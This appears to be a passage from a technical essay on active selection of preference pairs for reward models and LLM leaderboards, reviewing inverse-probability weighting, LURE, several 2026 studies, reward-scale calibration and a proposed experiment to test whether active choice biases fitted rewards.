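Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena, is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by people's votes between two models' responses to the same prompt. In 2024 its developers proposed an active rule that favoured the pairs whose comparison would most reduce uncertainty. They divided each vote's loss by the probability of choosing that pair, so that the scores would estimate what uniform sampling of pairs would give. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so a uniform rule would pick each with probability 0.53%. If the active rule picks one pair with probability 2%, each vote on that pair has 0.26 times the weight it would have under uniform sampling.

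Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, report that LM Arena still uses parametric Bradley-Terry models. They propose defining the score without assuming Bradley-Terry. One option is the Borda score, a language model's average probability of beating each of the others. In the three-response example, the Borda scores of A, B and C are 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, whichever pairs the developer labels.

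Another option is to choose the rewards whose differences are closest to the true log-odds by least squares, weighting every pair equally. In the example, this gives an A–C gap of 1.33, compared with 1.37 for the Kullback-Leibler fit to equal numbers of labels. So even with the mix of pairs fixed, the answer depends on how the analyst measures closeness.

To estimate these scores, Frauen and colleagues first train any machine-learning model to predict preferences, and then use the labels to correct its errors. For a Borda score, the corrected estimate of a preference probability is

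μ̂ + (S/π)(y − μ̂),

where μ̂ is the prediction, π is the probability of querying the pair, and S is 1 if the rule queries it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prediction is 0.60, the truth is 0.73 and π is 0.1. In a tenth of cases, the formula adds ten times the observed error. The average correction is therefore 0.13, exactly the amount by which the prediction was too low.

In simulations with 1,000 observations, nominal 95% intervals for Borda scores contained the true value 94% of the time with the correction and 17% without it. For the least-squares Bradley-Terry scores, the figures were 90% and 9%. When the Bradley-Terry model was exactly right, the more robust method was less precise than an estimator that assumed the model.

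The method also provides a way to choose which pairs to label, giving higher probabilities to pairs on which people disagree and which strongly affect the scores, while keeping every probability above a chosen minimum. In the simulations, the gain over random labelling was small. The error for the Bradley-Terry scores was 2.86 instead of 2.97, and the margins of error overlapped. The theory assumes that observations are independent and that selection probabilities depend only on the prompt and pair. It can therefore cover a second round of labelling designed using labels from an earlier round, but not a rule that updates after every label.

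Developers can read the probabilities from their own query program, but other analysts have to estimate them. In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) study "selection in observability", where a comparison enters the data only if a person considered both items. They use each item's characteristics to estimate the probability that it is observable, then multiply the two items' probabilities to get the probability for the pair. Each comparison is weighted by the inverse of that probability, so a comparison between two popular wines with probabilities of 0.5 each gets a weight of 4. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, the weight is 20.

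Chen and colleagues applied this method to 311,089 transactions from a Taiwanese wine retailer and recommended wines better than a popularity-based benchmark did. That comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the preference model differs from the benchmark in other ways too. The weights also can't fix a problem with the data. Chen and colleagues infer that a customer prefers one type of wine to another if the customer bought the first and not the second, so whether a comparison enters the data depends on the customer's tastes as well as on what the customer saw.

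### When removing the bias helps

Farquhar and colleagues developed weights for the usual setting in machine learning, where the rule picks points from a finite pool and never picks the same one twice. Plain inverse weights are wrong here because the remaining pool shrinks after every pick. Their preferred estimator, LURE, multiplies the loss at the m-th of M picks from a pool of N by

1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

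where q is the probability of that pick. Suppose the developer labels 10 points out of 100. For the first pick, the weight is 0.27 if the rule chose the point with probability 0.05, and 4.64 if it chose it with probability 0.002. With uniform sampling, or after labelling the whole pool, every weight is 1.

LURE gives an unbiased estimate of the average loss for a model chosen independently of the labels. When LURE is used to train a model, overfitting adds a second bias. Selecting hard points makes the average loss look too high, while overfitting makes it look too low. If each shifts the training loss by 0.1, the two errors cancel and the unweighted loss is correct, so removing only the selection error makes the estimate 0.1 too low.

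This explains why weighting helped in linear regression, where overfitting was small compared with the selection bias, but not in neural networks. The networks were image classifiers with about 80,000 parameters, trained on unbalanced, noisy data. LURE removed the selection bias from the loss estimate without raising its variance, but the classifiers trained with it were slightly less accurate. Several variations of the experiment gave similar or slightly worse results for the weighted models.

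Farquhar and colleagues conclude that weighting is more likely to help if the model overfits little, the data are highly unbalanced and the selection rule's probabilities are close to optimal. Weighting matters less if the training data already differ from the data the model will be used on. By these criteria, weighting is more likely to help a linear reward head with fixed features and many labels than a large network trained on a few hundred labels. But their experiments did not use preference pairs. An image classifier with enough parameters can come close to any set of class probabilities, whereas a reward model that gives each response one number can't represent a cycle of preferences, however many parameters it has. Even a large reward model may therefore have systematic errors that depend on the mix of pairs.

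Kalkanli and colleagues object that reweighting still treats the labels as independent and leaves out their selection term, but leaving it out causes no error when the rule for choosing pairs is logged. The weights are meant to determine which compromise results from fitting a wrong model, so an analyst may need them even if the labels are independent.

Later work has used LURE to evaluate finished models, as Farquhar and colleagues had suggested. In active testing, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2021, a rule chooses which test points to label, and LURE estimates the average loss over the whole test pool. For a reward model, the test points would be pairs held out from training. In this setting, active selection can reduce the variance of the estimate. If the rule picked pairs with probability proportional to their loss, the estimate would exactly equal the pool's average loss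 after any number of labels. In practice, the losses are unknown until people label the pairs, so the rule has to use predicted losses.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) still uses LURE as the standard estimator for this task. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) points out that LURE can't revise old weights when the predictions improve, which matters for adaptive rules because their early probabilities come from the least informed predictions. If the rule wrongly gives a high-loss pair a very low probability at the start and happens to pick it, that pair's large weight stays in the average and can greatly increase the variance.

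## What experiments with active reward modelling measure

Most experiments on active reward modelling compare query rules by the quality of the reward model each produces from a given number of labels. Quality usually means how well the model orders responses. Even a well-run experiment of this kind may not show whether the rewards have the right scale, or whether a 95% interval for a reward difference has correct coverage.

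### Labels from a stronger reward model

Shen and colleagues compared eight query rules on two sets of Anthropic prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters generated the responses. The researchers took the labels from an existing, stronger reward model and treated its rewards as the truth. The reward model they trained was a small network that took a language model's internal representation of each prompt and response as input.

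The test set had 2,000 new prompts with 500 responses each. The two measures were the rank correlation, within each prompt, between the new reward model's rewards and those of the labelling model, and the best-of-500 reward, which is the labelling model's reward for the response that the new model scores highest. Over five repetitions, D-optimality and its past-aware version did better than the other rules on both measures, and their results varied less. They did best with small batches and frequent retraining.

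Comparing responses across prompts helped every rule, and the entropy rule most. A plausible reason is that when two responses to the same prompt have nearly equal predicted rewards, they are often similar, so labelling the pair provides little information. Responses to different prompts can have equal predicted rewards but very different features.

The same model labels the pairs and scores the final picks, so the experiment measures how quickly a small network learns to imitate a larger one. Because the larger model gives each response a single number, its preferences can't form cycles. There are also no annotators who disagree, skip pairs or change their standards. The experiment therefore excludes most of the ways in which people depart from the Bradley-Terry model, although the small network may still be unable to reproduce the larger model's rewards exactly.

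### Large gaps against near ties

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested rules for choosing pairs on a larger scale and reached a different conclusion about which pairs are worth labelling. A pool of 30 language models supplied the candidate responses for each of about 60,000 prompts. A language model judge scored responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average was labelled as the preferred one in the pair.

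They trained a reward model on each resulting dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures whether reward models score better responses above worse ones. They separately fine-tuned a language model on the same pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model, and tested it on mathematics, instruction following, factual questions and chat. The table gives the gains over the starting model, which scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 0.506 on the other four benchmarks.

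| Rule | Pair it records | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Average gain after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain win probability | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that are probably good | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its most plausible challenger | 0.230 | 0.016 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One probably good and one probably bad | 0.312 | 0.127 |
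| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst, after judging all 30 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four and a random other, after judging all four | 0.287 | 0.036 |
| DeltaQwen | A large model's response over a small one's, without judging | 0.100 | 0.137 |

InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, where an algorithm learns from comparisons which option is best. All three did worse than random choice after fine-tuning. On RewardBench 2, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB did worse than random choice, while InfoMax did not differ significantly from it (Melikidze and colleagues treat only differences of at least 0.02 as significant). Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses, as intended, but paired them with other good ones, so the data lacked the contrasts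 that training needed.

The two new rules, double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, select pairs with large gaps. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs worked better than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in pairs was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match training on the full dataset without active choice. DeltaQwen had the best fine-tuning result and by far the worst reward model, so good results in either fine-tuning or reward modelling don't guarantee good results in the other.

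MaxMin breaks the argument's third premise because it picks the pair after the judge has scored the responses. UltraFeedback also picks the pair after scoring, but it draws the loser at random, which preserves the Bradley-Terry likelihood if the judge's choices follow a conditional logit. MaxMin did better on both outcomes, but it also used 30 judged responses per prompt instead of four, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Still, a good benchmark score isn't evidence that a selection rule preserves the likelihood.

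There may be no correct reward scale here. If the judge would give the same scores on a second reading, the same response wins every time, so its true win probability is 1, which no finite reward gap can produce. The size of the fitted gaps then depends on training time and the strength of any regularization penalty.

### Getting every winner right

Zhao and Jun prove how many labels their main method needs for the fitted model to identify the preferred response in every pair in the pool, with a probability that the developer chooses in advance. The proof assumes a linear reward, a correct preference model and no exact ties. The number of labels depends mainly on the hardest pair, the one with the most uncertainty relative to its true gap. They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels for any method with the same guarantee. The leading term of their method's label count matches this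 bound up to a factor that grows with the largest true gap.

An example with ten unknown weights shows where the reduction in labels comes from. Each pair depends on one weight, and the true gaps are 1 for nine pairs and 0.1 for the tenth. A rule based only on uncertainty labels all the pairs about equally often until the hardest one is settled. That takes a number of labels proportional to 10/0.1² = 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their simpler greedy rule stops labelling a pair once its winner is clear, so it needs a number proportional to 10 + 1/0.1² = 110. Its estimates of the nine larger gaps remain imprecise because it needs only their signs.

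The proof also has to account for the effect of earlier labels on which pairs are chosen later. During the main rounds, the method keeps a list of the pairs it selects. At the end, people label the whole list again, and the final model uses only the new labels. The list is complete before any of the new labels exist, so a confidence bound for fixed designs applies, but every pair on the list needs a second label. The greedy rule involves no relabelling and fits the model directly to the adaptively collected labels.

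Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on human choices from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, using a linear reward on fixed features and batches of 50 labels. Over 50 runs, rewards trained on the pairs it selected predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained with five other rules, including random choice. They also picked better responses from sets of eight on 1,000 prompts, according to two large reward models, although the lead over some rules was within the margin of error. Each pair keeps the same recorded choice in every run, so the runs differ only in how the data were divided. The variation between runs therefore excludes label noise, which an interval for a reward difference has to include.

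One of the five comparison rules, a version of "selective sampling", used the labels it was supposed to be requesting. It picks the first pair it meets whose gap has a lower confidence bound below 0.1, and it measures the gap in favour of the response the person chose. For a pair with an estimated gap of 1 and a margin of 0.5 either way, the lower bound is 0.5 if the person agreed with the model, so the rule skips the pair. If the person disagreed, the gap becomes −1 and the bound −1.5, so the rule selects it. The data then contain too many labels that contradict the model, which may help explain why selective sampling fell furthest behind in the best-of-eight test.

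In a separate simulation of the main method, Zhao and Jun count the pairs whose estimated gap is larger than its estimated uncertainty. This count tends to be higher when the intervals are narrower or the estimated gaps are larger. It doesn't measure coverage, which one could compute in the same simulation by checking how often the intervals contain the known true gaps.

### When random choice does as well

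*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of active and random choice. It uses 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking, spinning a pen in a robotic hand and navigating a maze. Each pair consists of two short stretches of movement instead of two responses. Each reward model started with eight labels and then received 60 more, from a pool of 150,000 pairs.

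The method keeps a normal distribution over 200 combinations of the network's weights, instead of over every weight, and updates it after each label. Sampling 100 plausible reward models from this distribution takes little compute. The query rule then looks for pairs on which the sampled models make confident but conflicting predictions. It scores each pair by expected information gain, which is the entropy of the average prediction (the predictive entropy) minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two sampled models give response 1 probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the average is 0.5 and the gain is 0.693 − 0.199 = 0.494. If both models give 0.5, the gain is zero, although the predictive entropy is still 0.693.

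Zhou and Biyik tested this rule with five ways of representing uncertainty and compared each with random choice. They measured the log-likelihood of 3,000 test labels, averaged over the course of learning and rescaled. Active choice improved this score by 0.12 for an ensemble of networks, by 0.04 and 0.03 for two other methods, and by 0.01 for their own method. The 0.01 gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and they conclude that active and random choice performed equally well with their method. Active choice was slightly worse for dropout, which creates variants of one network by switching off some of its units.

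The selection rule mattered too. When the rule was predictive entropy, or disagreement between the sampled models, active choice did not beat random choice for either of the two best methods.

The simulated labels came from the Bradley-Terry model itself, with enough noise that the worse movement won 5% to 15% of the time. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers instead, no active version beat its random counterpart, and no method predicted the labels well. They suggest the workers had different preferences, which a single reward function can't represent. Zhao and Jun did find an advantage with human choices, so human labels don't always remove the benefit. But Zhao and Jun measured accuracy, which, unlike log-likelihood, counts a correct prediction equally whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

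Zhou and Biyik also checked calibration, meaning whether, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. On one task, over three runs, their method had the lowest average calibration error. This check is the closest any of these five papers comes to checking the reward scale. It compares predictions only with labels, so it doesn't test interval coverage.

### The right order on the wrong scale

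*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) simulated the ranking of 5 to 25 items, with 5 to 30 comparisons per item and 50 runs of each setting. It compared six ways of choosing pairs, scoring each by how far the estimated ranking was from the true one. The entropy rule did best at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise level, a new rule designed to separate the items' estimated scores gave better rankings.

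In a moderately noisy setting, replacing 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses made little difference to the ranking, but it would change the scale a lot. With Bradley-Terry labels, a true gap of 2 means that the better item wins 88% of the time. The coin tosses reduce this to 77%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.19. A true gap of 4 shrinks to 1.64. The order is unchanged, but the second gap appears 38% larger than the first instead of twice as large. The coin tosses would have this effect under any query rule, so the example concerns the measure, not active choice.

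Tripling every reward also leaves each rank correlation, pairwise winner and best-of-500 pick unchanged, but it changes the predicted probabilities. If the true reward gap is 1, the higher-reward response is preferred with probability 0.73, and predicting that probability gives an expected log-loss of 0.58. A fitted gap of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 and an expected loss of 0.86, which is worse than the 0.69 from predicting 0.5 for every pair. In one of Zhou and Biyik's comparisons, dropout with five sampled models also scored worse than this. It ended with an average log-likelihood of −0.77, so setting all its reward gaps to zero would have improved the score.

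A query rule can therefore improve the ranking while distorting the scale. It might collect the comparisons that determine the order but few that limit the size of the fitted gaps, as happened with the adaptively paired school essays. The separation rule needs particular care because Jayasinghe and colleagues designed it to raise a reliability ratio, and stretched scales inflated a similar ratio in schools.

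Their theory does cover the scores themselves. For a fixed set of items and a correct Bradley-Terry model, they prove that the posterior converges to the true scores if the rule for choosing pairs uses only past data and every pair keeps a positive share of the comparisons. If the information per comparison also converges, the posterior approaches a normal distribution with the usual covariance. The entropy rule and the new rules may stop sampling some pairs, so they propose adding random exploration.

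A developer who only wants the best of several responses to one prompt can ignore the scale of the rewards, but the scale does affect a policy trained on them. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength τ, for drifting from the original policy. The ideal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/τ), where r is its reward. If there are only two responses, equally likely at first, and their rewards differ by 1, the better one ends up with a probability of 88% when τ is 0.5. Tripling the rewards raises this to 99.8%. No single τ can correct rewards that are stretched for some prompts and not for others.

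Such errors may not show up in policy performance. Zhou and Biyik's reward models differed clearly in log-likelihood, but the policies trained on them performed about equally well. Zhou and Biyik normalised the rewards before training the policies, which removes any uniform scaling.

Adding rewards also requires a common scale. If response 1 scores 1 higher on helpfulness and response 2 scores 2 higher on harmlessness, the sum favours response 2. Tripling the helpfulness model's scale would reverse that choice. Scale matters too when a developer stops labelling a pair once the interval around its estimated reward gap excludes zero. If the interval extends 1 either side of the estimate, a gap of 0.4 leaves the winner uncertain, but overstating that gap as 1.2 would end the labelling. Anyone who reads the predicted probability as the share of people who prefer a response needs the probability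 itself to be accurate.

### A test of the argument

An experiment on whether active choice does harm would hold everything else constant. It could start with 3,000 pairs drawn at random from the prompts and responses that the reward model will score in use. Twenty people would label each pair, giving 60,000 labels. The experimenters would set aside 1,000 pairs for testing, whose prompts appear in none of the other pairs. Each time a query rule selected one of the remaining 2,000 pairs, they would draw one of that pair's twenty labels at random. They could then repeat the experiment hundreds of times without paying for new labels.

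Each repetition fits the same model, with the same penalty and number of labels, to three datasets:

- labels on randomly chosen pairs
- labels on pairs that an active rule chose as it went along
- fresh labels on exactly the pairs that the active rule chose.

The third dataset uses the last step of Zhao and Jun's method. It has the same mix of pairs as the second, but the choice of pairs no longer depends on the labels used in the fit. In the earlier two-label example, A's share of wins averaged 0.625, but it would average 0.5 with new labels for the same comparisons.

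For calibration, the experimenters would run a logistic regression of the test labels on the predicted reward gaps. A slope of 1 means that the scale is right on average, and a tripled scale gives a slope of 1/3. Even with one label on each of the 1,000 test pairs and predicted gaps of about 1, the slope's standard error would be about 0.07, which is small enough to detect a scale that is 50% too wide (a slope of 0.67). They should also compare slopes between types of prompt, since gaps that are too wide for some prompts and too narrow for others can average out.

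Measuring coverage requires a true value for each gap. The experimenters can fit the model once to all the labels on the 2,000 pairs, weighting every pair equally, and treat the gaps it predicts for the test pairs as the true values. Estimates from randomly chosen pairs approach these values as the number of labels grows, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. The experimenters would then count how often the 95% intervals contain these values. With 400 repetitions, the estimated coverage for any one gap has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a true coverage of 92% would usually be distinguishable from 95%. A linear reward on fixed features is the natural starting point because its intervals have a standard formula.

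The experimenters should run everything twice, first with answers simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry model and then with people's real answers. The model is correct in the simulated run, so misspecification can't cause any failure there. If the intervals fail with the adaptive labels but not with the fresh ones, the cause is the dependence of later choices on earlier answers. If they fail with both but not with random labelling, the active rule picks a mix of pairs from which the model can't be estimated well with that many labels.

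A problem that appears only with human answers suggests that the model is wrong. In that case, if the active rule chose pairs at random with known probabilities, reweighting its labels towards an equal mix should bring the adaptive fit closer to the random one. Experimenters should report the rankings separately from the slope and the coverage, because the rankings might favour the active rule in all these cases.
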